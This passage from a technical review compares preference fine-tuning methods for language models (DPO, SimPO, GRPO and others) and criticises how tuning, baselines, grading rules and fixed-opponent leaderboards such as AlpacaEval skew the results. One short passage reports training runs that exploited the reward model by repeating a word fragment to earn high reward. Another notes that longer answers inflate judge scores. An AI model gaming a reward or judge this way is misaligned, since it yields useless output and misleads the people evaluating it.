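The second version of the paper, from July 2024, added three older baselines, RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO. None of them beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, so SimPO's lead there remained 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard, CPO trained from Mistral-Instruct had a win rate of 22.6%, ahead of SimPO's 21.0%. SimPO's narrow first place in that setting had depended on leaving CPO out. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's responses were about 50% longer and that Arena-Hard, as they used it, had no length penalty.

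The third version keeps these baselines, but for Llama-3-Base, its main table and appendix assign the same three sets of scores to different methods, apparently because someone mixed up the rows. The error affects only the three new baselines, none of which comes near SimPO in either table.

A more important change, also from July 2024, was an extra experiment in which the researchers labelled the Llama-3-Instruct data with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, and retrained every method.

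| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| IPO | 46.8% | 42.4% | 36.6% |
| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 36.5% |

DPO tied with SimPO before the correction for length. SimPO still led after the correction because its responses were about 11% shorter than DPO's. On Arena-Hard, IPO matched SimPO. Meng and colleagues concluded that better data and a strong starting model reduce the differences between algorithms.

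For this experiment, SimPO used a β of 10 and a γ of 3, both far outside the ranges in the original search. The paper doesn't list new ranges for the baselines. An experiment from September 2024 showed that SimPO's score also depended heavily on the learning rate.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct before training | 26.0% | 78.5% |
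| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| SimPO, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

SimPO beats DPO's 48.2% only at the highest rate. A researcher who used SimPO as a baseline at either of the lower rates, both of which look reasonable, would have concluded that it was worse than DPO. The highest rate also lowered the model's mathematics score by 21 points, a loss that AlpacaEval 2 doesn't measure. DPO also lost mathematical ability in the same experiment, so this is no reason to prefer DPO, but it shows that the benchmark used for tuning can determine which settings look best.

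The Gemma-2-9B results are a smaller example. The paper lists one DPO model and three SimPO models with different learning rates. All three SimPO models beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 3.2 to 4.6 points, so that lead is fairly secure. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9% and the SimPO models scored 58.3%, 59.1% and 58.3%. SimPO leads there only at the best of its three learning rates, and the 0.2-point difference is too small to mean much.

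### Reruns and borrowed scores

*AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes another variant, reports new runs of both DPO and SimPO. The table shows SimPO's lead over DPO, in points, as reported in each paper.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, *SimPO* | AlpacaEval 2, *AlphaPO* | Arena-Hard, *SimPO* | Arena-Hard, *AlphaPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 5.3 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 4.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | −1.3 |
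| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 | unclear |

SimPO kept its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all three settings, though the lead changed by 1 to 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the two methods switched places for Llama-3-Instruct, but neither paper's difference is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The last cell is unclear because *AlphaPO* reports a DPO score of 33.4%, which is outside its own confidence interval of 35.5% to 38.0%. Either the score or the interval must be wrong, and if it is the score, DPO was probably ahead.

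Many papers do not rerun their baselines. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) takes most of the figures in one comparison from the SimPO paper and adds its own method's results. Borrowing saves a lot of computation, and Meng and colleagues had encouraged others to adopt their settings. But a borrowed score depends on the original search range, software and judge, so any later improvement in these can look like an advantage of the new method. The 2025 paper also made a more convincing comparison by rerunning SimPO on two newer models, with three learning rates for each.

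*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still repeats the original claim in its strongest form, that SimPO "consistently outperforms DPO", and recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners. The claim fairly describes length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, but not Arena-Hard results or raw win rates with better data.

### Which part of the change helps

Meng and colleagues added SimPO's changes to DPO one at a time to test whether SimPO's lead came only from hyperparameter search. If it did, the individual changes would not be expected to help DPO.

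| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Base | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| DPO with a margin | 15.2% | 23.0% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Adding length normalization to DPO closed more than 90% of its gap with SimPO on Mistral-Base but made DPO worse on Mistral-Instruct. The researchers say this happened because preferred and rejected responses differed in length in a way a model could exploit in the Base setting, but had similar lengths in the Instruct setting. Much of SimPO's apparent advantage on Mistral-Base therefore comes from correcting for a length difference in one dataset.

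The margin did not help DPO in either setting, and Zhao, Winata and colleagues found the same in their own experiments, where DPO's performance fell steadily as the margin grew. They also searched the settings of DPO and IPO separately and found DPO better on AlpacaEval 2. Their explanation for the margin is that it stands in for the missing reference policy. If ℓ is a response's average log-probability per token, DPO with length normalisation and SimPO are the two ends of one family of losses:

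$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_{\pi}(y_w)-\ell_{\pi}(y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]-(1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Setting α to 0 gives SimPO, and setting it to 1 gives length-normalised DPO. The researchers first found the best γ with α at 0, then searched for the best α. An intermediate value performed better than either 0 or 1.

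The tuning in this comparison favors the mixture. The mixture is identical to one rival at α = 0 and to the other at α = 1, so the best α found in the search can't score worse than either on the test used for tuning. Some gain is therefore almost certain even if the mixture has no real advantage. A test on fresh prompts, with an equal number of trials for each method, would show how much of the gain is real.

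RainbowPO, the resulting method, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 51.7%. SimPO's published score from the same starting model is higher, at 53.7%, but Meng and colleagues also measured a higher score for the model before preference fine-tuning, 26.0%. The two evaluations differ too much to safely rank the methods by their published scores.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski and colleagues studied ORPO and ASFT, which combine SFT and preference learning in one stage. They gave both methods a separate SFT stage and a β to tune, as DPO has. This raised ASFT's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by about 8 points and brought both methods roughly level with DPO. The two losses had seemed worse than DPO's largely because of how people had been using them. Whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair or treats each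 response separately mattered more than which particular loss was used.

The Allen Institute for AI ran its own comparison of DPO, SimPO, PPO and length-normalised DPO while developing Tülu 3, a family of open models (Lambert and colleagues, 2024). The team started from an early SFT checkpoint and used UltraFeedback. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the checkpoint's average score, and SimPO fell below it. The team then tuned length-normalised DPO further and adopted it.

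The Tülu average covers knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as chat, so this result may not contradict the SimPO paper. SimPO's loss of mathematical ability at high learning rates would lower its average substantially. The team also tried only a few settings for SimPO, so the result is good evidence of what worked for Tülu 3 but weaker evidence of how SimPO would compare after equal tuning.

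### Peak and typical performance

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with *PO*, objected to the common practice of comparing a new method's best run with a baseline at fixed default settings. Most users can't run a large search for the best settings, so the researchers also examined how well each method does without them. The "*PO" in the title means any preference optimisation method.

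They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, which they call LN-DPO. The training data was the reduced SafeRLHF set on which Xu and colleagues had compared PPO and DPO, and the test prompts came from Anthropic's dialogue data. A separate reward model from OpenAssistant judged the responses. For each learning rate, the grid contained:

- five values of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5
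- six values of β for LN-DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5
- 24 combinations for SimPO, with β from 1.0 to 2.5 and γ from 0.5 to 1.6.

They then compared the methods head to head, first at each method's best settings and then at settings that beat 75% of the others in that method's grid.

| Comparison | Settings | First method wins | Second method wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | Best | 51.1% | 47.5% |
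| SimPO against DPO | 75th percentile | 54.3% | 44.3% |
| LN-DPO against DPO | Best | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| LN-DPO against DPO | 75th percentile | 51.8% | 45.7% |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | Best | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 75th percentile | 50.1% | 47.3% |

At their best, SimPO and DPO are nearly equal. SimPO's win rate is 51.8% with the remaining cases counted as ties. At the 75th percentile it is 55.0%, which makes the lead in log-odds almost three times as large. DPO also produced relatively many models that scored below the SFT model, so a user with a small budget risks making the model worse.

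The best score shows what a method can achieve after a wide search, which matters to a large developer or to a researcher who wants to know whether a loss can reach higher scores. The typical score shows what a user can expect after a few tries. Suppose one method's scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and another's average 21 with a standard deviation of 1. The second leads by a point on average after one trial, but the first catches up at about four trials and leads by more than half a point after ten. Which method is better therefore depends on the number of trials, and a paper that reports only one budget hides this.

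The two measures also have different biases. The best result from a grid tends to improve as the grid grows, so SimPO may owe its small lead at the top to having 24 combinations when DPO had five. A percentile avoids this problem but depends on how sensibly the researchers chose the range. DPO's values of β spanned a factor of 50, and lower values generally did better, so the grid included several that an informed user would avoid. SimPO's values were much closer together and near those its developers had recommended. Part of DPO's larger fall may therefore come from the grid instead of the method. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point mainly because it is less sensitive to its settings. A comparison of equally informed ranges would test that claim better.

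### How much DPO varies with its own settings

In October 2026, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues published *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, a much more detailed study of DPO alone. They trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using SFT and then DPO on a public collection called Dolci. For every size they used the same grid of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), extending it where a size seemed to need it. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks judged by a language model and on seven fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

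At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of the 16 settings in a grid differed by 295 Elo points. The best model would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time, although both started from the same SFT model and used the same data and loss. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 Elo points, a win rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings fell below the SFT model. If the 176-point gain is for the best setting, the worst model is about 119 points below SFT and would win only a third of comparisons with it.

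In the original paper, SimPO's leads over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 correspond to roughly 30 to 75 Elo points under the Bradley–Terry model. This comparison is rough because the models and judges differ, but poorly chosen DPO settings could clearly produce a lead several times larger than those reported for new variants. They could also make preference fine-tuning itself look useless.

Each setting had only one training seed, so some of the 295-point gap must be noise, and comparing the highest and lowest of 16 runs exaggerates that noise. But noise can't be the main explanation, because the nine shared settings ranked similarly on chat across the separately trained 4B, 8B and 14B models, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.82.

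#### Settings do not transfer reliably

Mahadik and colleagues found that copying good settings from a similar experiment instead of tuning often fails. Settings that were good for chat on the 0.6B model also tended to be good on the 1.7B model, but how well settings worked on these two models correlated negatively with how well they worked on all three larger models (−0.72 to −0.13). By average score across all 11 benchmarks, the best settings for the 1.7B model were the worst available choice for the 4B model.

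Changing the preference data caused similar reversals. The researchers repeated the shared grid with UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models, and measured the regret from reusing the settings that had performed best on Dolci. A regret of 0 means the reused settings were the best of the nine, and 1 means they were the worst.

| Model size | Regret from reusing Dolci's best settings on UltraFeedback |
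|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

At the two largest sizes, the best settings for one dataset were the worst for the other. The preferred values were at the edges of the grid, so the optimum for either dataset may lie outside it. One pair of datasets also can't show how common such reversals are. Still, using the original paper's hyperparameters is weak evidence that a baseline is strong if the model or data has changed.

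#### Validation loss is a poor guide

Another option is to choose the settings with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs, which requires no judge and no generated text. Across the five model sizes, this method had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the fixed tests, so the chosen model was on average at least halfway from the best to the worst. At 0.6B, it picked the worst model for chat.

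One reason is that β appears inside the loss, so losses at different values of β are on different scales. But the problem remained when the researchers varied only the learning rate and kept β the same. The correlation between loss and overall benchmark performance then ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model.

The benchmark used to select settings also matters. For the 4B model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and five times higher for the fixed tests. If a paper tunes its new method for chat but takes a DPO baseline that someone else tuned for fixed tests, the comparison is uneven even if both searches had the same number of trials. The chat benchmarks agreed fairly well with one another, though, and two judges ranked the settings almost identically for every model above 0.6B.

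#### A fair search can be affordable

The complete study used about 11,800 H100 GPU-hours, which few academic groups could devote to tuning a baseline. But much of that search was unnecessary for finding good settings. After 30% of training, the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. For the 4B model, the top-ranked settings at that point were also the best at the end.

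A researcher can therefore train every candidate for a third of the usual time and finish only the most promising ones. In simulations based on the recorded runs, search methods that learn from earlier trials also beat random search when the budget was large enough for them to get past their first guesses. Researchers can use both techniques on the baseline as well as the new method, so they have little excuse for tuning only one of the two methods.

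## Two large controlled comparisons and why they disagree

A study can avoid tuning asymmetry by training many methods and treating them all alike. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried the same number of settings for every method, and DPO finished near the top, clearly ahead of SFT. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, used the same settings for every method, and DPO lost to SFT at 1.5 billion parameters but beat it at 7 billion.

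| | Spangher and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | over 3,500 | about 240 |
| Starting models | Gemma 2B after SFT on the task | Qwen2.5 chat models, 0.5B to 7B |
| What is equal | size of the search | the settings themselves |
| Role of SFT | starting point for the other methods | a rival method with its own data |
| DPO's training pairs | collected during training | generated beforehand |
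| Main measure | win rate over the SFT model | accuracy on grade-school mathematics |

The fourth row explains much of the disagreement. Spangher and colleagues' finding that DPO beats SFT means that DPO improved a model that had already been through SFT. Li started both methods from the same chat model and gave them different data, so that comparison shows which of two alternatives worked better. Model size can't explain the different results for DPO, because the models are nearly the same size (2B and 1.5B).

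### An equal search for every method

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google, used the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. For each method, they varied the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty, and a third setting specific to that method, which they chose after talking to its developers. Each setting had three values, giving 27 combinations per method.

They picked each method's best run by its reward and its word overlap with reference texts. Two language-model judges, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then compared that run's responses to 200 prompts with the SFT model's. The results table covers 18 methods, although the abstract counts seventeen. These are eight of them:

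| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| DPO | 62% | 69% | 67% | 69% |
| REINFORCE | 60% | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 64% | 68% | 52% | 58% |
| IPO | 66% | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| PPO | 54% | 58% | 57% | 59% |
| KTO | 52% | 57% | 56% | 59% |

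GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) draws several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the expected score, so it doesn't need PPO's value function. Best-of-n cloning is supervised training on the best of n samples.

GRPO, DPO and the two REINFORCE methods did well on both tasks. The abstract names these methods, along with IPO and best-of-n cloning, as consistently the best. This overstates the results for the last two, because on dialogue IPO only broke even with the SFT model and best-of-n cloning did slightly worse than PPO.

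The order within that leading group is uncertain. With 200 prompts, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 60% against SFT. Two methods would have to differ by about 14 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference. With the larger judge, DPO leads PPO by 11 and 10 points, a little over two standard errors in each case. GRPO's 6-point lead over DPO on summaries could easily be due to chance.

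Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%, which makes the win rates even harder to interpret. If the judge picked the wrong response at random 30% of the time, a model that truly won every comparison would score only 70%, and DPO's 69% would correspond to a true win rate of 97.5%. This is hard to believe, so the errors are probably systematic. The judge may favor some of the same superficial features as the reward model, which would inflate the scores of methods that exploit them. Some runs did exploit the reward model, earning high rewards with repetitive output. One example in the appendix is a fragment of a word repeated until the end of the response.

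### Was the search equally useful to every method?

The 27 combinations covered more of the important settings for some methods than for others. PPO's third setting was the temperature at which it samples responses during training. The search did not vary batch size or advantage normalisation, which helped turn PPO from a failure into a success in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. Spangher and colleagues suspect that PPO performed poorly because its limit on each update and the KL penalty together constrained it too much. They could have tested this by loosening the limit, but they did not vary it.

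The range of learning rates didn't suit any of the methods especially well. About two thirds of the best runs used the lowest value, 10⁻⁷, and none used the highest, 10⁻⁵. DPO did best at the lowest rate on every task, so an even lower one might have worked better. Several other methods did best at 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't among the three search values listed in the paper, so the search can't have been exactly as described.

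In the paper, the best value of the DPO setting β on summaries was zero. In the standard DPO loss, a β of zero gives every model the same loss, so training would do nothing. The paper's β must therefore stand for some additional penalty, so its value doesn't apply to ordinary DPO software.

Spangher and colleagues used an online version of DPO, which collects new preferences as the model changes. This avoids the problem Xu and colleagues found when stored responses differ from the model's own. Ahmadian and colleagues had reported that REINFORCE-style methods beat both PPO and DPO, but here online DPO and REINFORCE with baseline tied at 69% on both tasks with the larger judge. The fresh data may explain the difference, but Spangher and colleagues did not also run standard DPO, so their result is evidence for online DPO only.

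Under the Bradley–Terry model, these win rates imply that DPO would beat PPO about 61% of the time. With three improvements to PPO, Xu and colleagues found that it won 56% of direct comparisons with DPO. Both results can be right, since the first comparison gave the two methods an equal tuning search and Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more heavily.

### Equal settings for every method

Li wrote the OXRL software framework, in which all methods share the same code except for the loss and anything else a method requires, such as a reference policy. This removes differences between codebases, which were a problem in earlier comparisons. Li trained every method with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a batch of eight prompts and three passes through the data, and set β to 0.1 for methods that use it.

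The training problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of its 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
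| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

SimPO goes from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT from the best method without reinforcement learning to the worst. Li calls this a complete inversion of the ranking and attributes it to model size. (IPO stayed ahead of KTO at both sizes, so it isn't quite complete.)

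SFT trained on GSM8K's own solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs that the model had generated itself. SFT's 5.3-point lead over DPO at 1.5B therefore shows only that correct solutions from outside helped this small model more than its own attempts did, not that imitation is a better way to learn than preference. The pairs presumably also improved as the models did, which would have given the preference methods better data at 7B than at 1.5B, while SFT's data stayed the same.

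### SimPO with a twentieth of its usual β

Li writes that the DPO variants ran with their "published default hyperparameters", but lists a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5 for SimPO. Meng and colleagues searched β values from 2.0 to 2.5 in their main SimPO experiments, and PyTorch's documentation gives a default β of 2.0. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), a later version of the study by Ahrabian and colleagues, recommends a β of 1.0 or 1.5.

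SimPO averages log-probabilities instead of summing them, so for a 100-token response, a β of 0.1 in DPO has roughly the same scale as a β of 10 in SimPO. Researchers who tune both methods therefore search different ranges. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, tries values between 0.01 and 0.3 for DPO and between 0.3 and 3.0 for SimPO.

To see what a very low β does, let Δ be the preferred response's lead over the rejected one in average log-probability per token. SimPO gives each pair a training weight, apart from a constant factor, of

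$$w = \sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

| Settings | Wrong order, Δ = −1 | Level, Δ = 0 | Right order, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With ordinary settings, training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks wrongly, but with Li's settings it pushes almost equally hard on every pair, including those the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A pair's weight doesn't fall to one half until Δ reaches γ/β, which is 5 with Li's values and between 0.12 and 0.8 across the ranges Meng and colleagues searched. At a Δ of 5, the preferred response's tokens are typically about 150 times as probable as the rejected response's. SimPO also has no reference policy to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point.

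*ξ-DPO* (2026) analyzes SimPO's loss and reaches a similar conclusion, that the results are highly sensitive to β because β determines how strongly training ignores pairs that are already well separated.

Li's other results also point to β as a cause of SimPO's poor result at 1.5B. AlphaPO, which builds on SimPO's per-token average, came second to last among the 20 variants. CPO, which also has no reference policy but doesn't divide by length and adds an imitation term, scored slightly above DPO. So dropping the reference policy doesn't by itself explain SimPO's result.

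SimPO came first at 7B with the same β, so that value doesn't always hurt it. But the experiment doesn't show how a properly tuned SimPO would rank at either size.

Li defends the lack of tuning as realistic, since many users rely on defaults, and says it avoided an enormous number of runs. But tuning would have been manageable. The 100 runs in the test of DPO variants took about 30 GPU-hours. Spangher and colleagues tried 27 settings for each of their methods. Doing the same for the 20 DPO variants would have taken about 160 GPU-hours at the same rate, slightly less than the roughly 176 that Li's whole study used for training.

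### Correct answers in the wrong format

GSM8K scores depend on how the grading program finds the answer. Strict matching, which Li uses for the main results, accepts an answer only in a prescribed format. Flexible extraction takes a number from the response whatever the format. An appendix compares the two on the original 3B runs, whose scores differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
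|---|---|---|
| 3B, starting model | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3B, SFT raises the model's score by 7 points under strict matching but lowers it by 19 points under flexible extraction. Whether DPO appears to help or hurt also depends on the grading rule.

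At 7B, SimPO no longer ranks first. Under flexible extraction, DPO ranks first and SimPO ranks fourth of the five. SFT still ranks last, so that half of the reversal remains, but the gap is smaller.

Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of unusually good formatting, but it could also come from the model writing past its answer. Flexible extraction usually takes the last number in the response, so a model that gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing can pass the strict test and fail the flexible one.

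The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) lists the previous generation of these chat models, Qwen2, at 64.1% on GSM8K for the 1.5B model and 85.7% for the 7B. Even after training, Li's best models from the newer generation reached only 58.0% at 1.5B and 85.8% at 7B, although the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) shows the newer 1.5B chat model improving substantially on its predecessor. The developer probably used a different prompt and grading rule, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the reported improvement may have come from learning the answer format, as in the mathematics papers that Chandak and colleagues examined.

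### Did model size cause the reversal?

Several things changed between 1.5B and 7B besides size. The 7B models were too large to train in full on Li's hardware, so Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate than full training, but Li kept it at 10⁻⁶. That may be one reason SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7B.

Li tested the effect of LoRA by comparing it with full training at 3B, and found almost no difference. However, this is a weak test because nearly all the 3B scores reflect format failures. Two of the three LoRA scores, 18.04% for SFT and 6.90% for SimPO, also match the original full-training scores exactly, which would be surprising if the models had really been trained differently.

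Training times raise another doubt. SFT took about 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 at 7B on the same type of GPU. A model with little more than twice the parameters shouldn't need 27 times as long for the same work, so the 7B runs may have differed in some way that Li doesn't describe.

The 7B results also lack a useful estimate of random variation. Li found that the component that shuffles the training data had not been using the random seed, so supposedly independent runs were identical. After fixing this, Li repeated the 1.5B runs, and SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so each 7B score effectively comes from one run. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points at 7B, which is about 1.4 standard errors when counting only the variation from the choice of test problems.

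Even so, it is quite plausible that rankings change with model size when the settings stay fixed. Mahadik and colleagues estimated that the best DPO learning rate for chat rose between the 0.6B and 1.7B models and then fell through 14B. A single rate will therefore suit DPO better at some sizes than at others, and another method may have a different pattern. The order of two methods could then reverse as models grow, even if neither is inherently better for large models. Testing this would require tuning both methods again at each size.

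### Twenty variants against DPO

Li also trained DPO and 19 other preference methods at 1.5B parameters, with five runs each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Eleven of the others scored higher and eight scored lower, ranging from 53.9% for ORPO to 38.2% for SimPO.

With 19 comparisons, some may look significant by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO's 4.1-point lead had a p-value of 0.013, so it was not significant after the correction. If all the variants were equal and the comparisons independent, at least one comparison would produce a p-value of 0.013 or lower about a fifth of the time. Only SimPO's 11.5-point deficit met the corrected threshold, and the unusual β makes that result hard to interpret.

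The correction is reasonable, but five runs per variant are too few to support the conclusion that changing the loss hardly matters. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a typical variant would have had to lead by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, which can't be right when a difference of 4 points didn't pass.

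Twelve of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss in all five runs, apparently because of the seed problem. Yet the paper lists varying accuracies for every method, which is also somewhat puzzling.

Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The estimate for the loss seems too low even on Li's own figures, where the four preference methods at 7B span 5.6 points under strict matching and 4.0 under flexible extraction. The test of 20 variants makes a very large improvement over DPO unlikely for this model and task, but it doesn't rule out the improvements of 2 to 4 points that many papers report.

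### Where the two studies agree

Both studies support ordinary DPO as a strong baseline. It was in the leading group on both tasks in the first study, and no variant was demonstrably better in the second. One study used online DPO and the other used stored pairs, so this agreement doesn't depend on a single version of the method.

Both comparisons also show that fairly simple reinforcement learning can work very well on small models. GRPO was among the best methods for Spangher and colleagues, and SGRPO had the highest score at 1.5B for Li, though it took about six times as long to train as SFT. Two close variants of SGRPO, which apply the loss to whole responses instead of single tokens, reached only 39.6% and 5.2%, so a paper that reports a win over "GRPO" needs to specify the version.

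Finally, a method's rank on one task is poor evidence of its rank on another. IPO matched DPO on summaries but fell 18 points behind it on dialogue. Li's trained 1.5B models differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only half a point on the harder MATH problems, less than the standard error of a single score. On three tests of general reasoning, they also differed by about half a point on average, so a developer who cares about those abilities would have had no reason to prefer any of the methods.

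## Leaderboards that compare every model with one fixed opponent

Spangher and colleagues could compare every method with the same SFT model because all their models started from it. Models on a public leaderboard come from many developers and share no starting point, so the organisers have to pick an opponent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, used in many of the papers above, each compare every entrant with one fixed opponent.

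Leaderboards use one fixed opponent to save money. With M models and N prompts, comparing every pair takes N × M(M − 1)/2 judgments, which grows roughly with the square of M. For 22 models and 750 prompts, that is 173,250 judgments, compared with 15,750 if one of the models is the fixed opponent. Adding another model later takes 16,500 more judgments when every pair is compared and 750 when the opponent is fixed. AlpacaEval's developers advertise a complete run for less than $10 in under three minutes.

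The saving depends on the assumption that a model's results against one opponent predict its results against others. AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge that their checks against human judgments did not test this assumption.

### From text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts from five earlier collections. In its first version, from 2023, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of text-davinci-003. The best models soon won more than 95% of the time, which left little room to tell them apart. On 3 January 2024, the developers released AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the fixed opponent and the judge, because they wanted a harder test that better reflected the state of the art.

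The table shows four models under both versions. The figures against text-davinci-003 come from AlpacaEval's own documentation, except that Xwin-LM's developers list the one for Llama-2-70b-chat. For GPT-4 Turbo, the source for GPT-4's score is a leaderboard snapshot in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), and the source for the rest is an archived table in Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*

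| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 92.7% | 13.9% | 4.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 5.8% | 3.7 |
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | 2.8% | 1.8 |

Llama-2-70b-chat's win rate fell from very high to very low even though the model itself did not change. Two papers could each report its "AlpacaEval win rate" and differ by 79 points.

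Changing the baseline from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo also changed which models the leaderboard separates clearly. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b-chat grew from 2.6 points to 9.7, while the gap between Vicuna-13B and text-davinci-001 shrank from 55 points to 3. Strong commercial models became easier to compare, but weak models, which at the time included most that academic groups could afford to train, became harder to compare.

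If the Bradley–Terry model held and only the opponent had changed, every model would have fallen by the same amount in log-odds. Three fell by roughly similar amounts, but text-davinci-001 fell by less than half as much. The new judge may partly explain this. Version 2.0 averages the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins, so even a very poor response can score a few percent.

Xwin-LM's developers reported results for their open chat models and several others against three opponents on the AlpacaEval prompts. These results show more directly how changing the opponent affects a model's score.

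| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 84.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 92.7% | 82.0% | 51.2% |
| Xwin-LM-13B | 91.8% | 81.8% | 55.3% |
| ChatGPT | 89.4% | 50.0% | 16.6% |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.2% | 75.8% | 41.9% |

GPT-4 ranks above Xwin-LM-13B when the fixed opponent is either text-davinci-003 or ChatGPT, but Xwin-LM-13B beats GPT-4 in 55.3% of direct comparisons. ChatGPT and WizardLM-13B look equal against text-davinci-003 but are 25 points apart against GPT-4.

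The Bradley–Terry model can't correct these scores. From the first column, it predicts win rates against GPT-4 of about 36% for Xwin-LM-13B and 29% for ChatGPT. The first prediction is 20 points too low and the second is 13 points too high. One cause may be the judge's bias toward long answers, a known problem with AlpacaEval.

### Length-controlled win rates

When GPT-4 Turbo is compared with its own ordinary responses, its win rate is 50% by definition. AlpacaEval's developers found that asking the model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. A model could therefore climb the leaderboard just by writing more.

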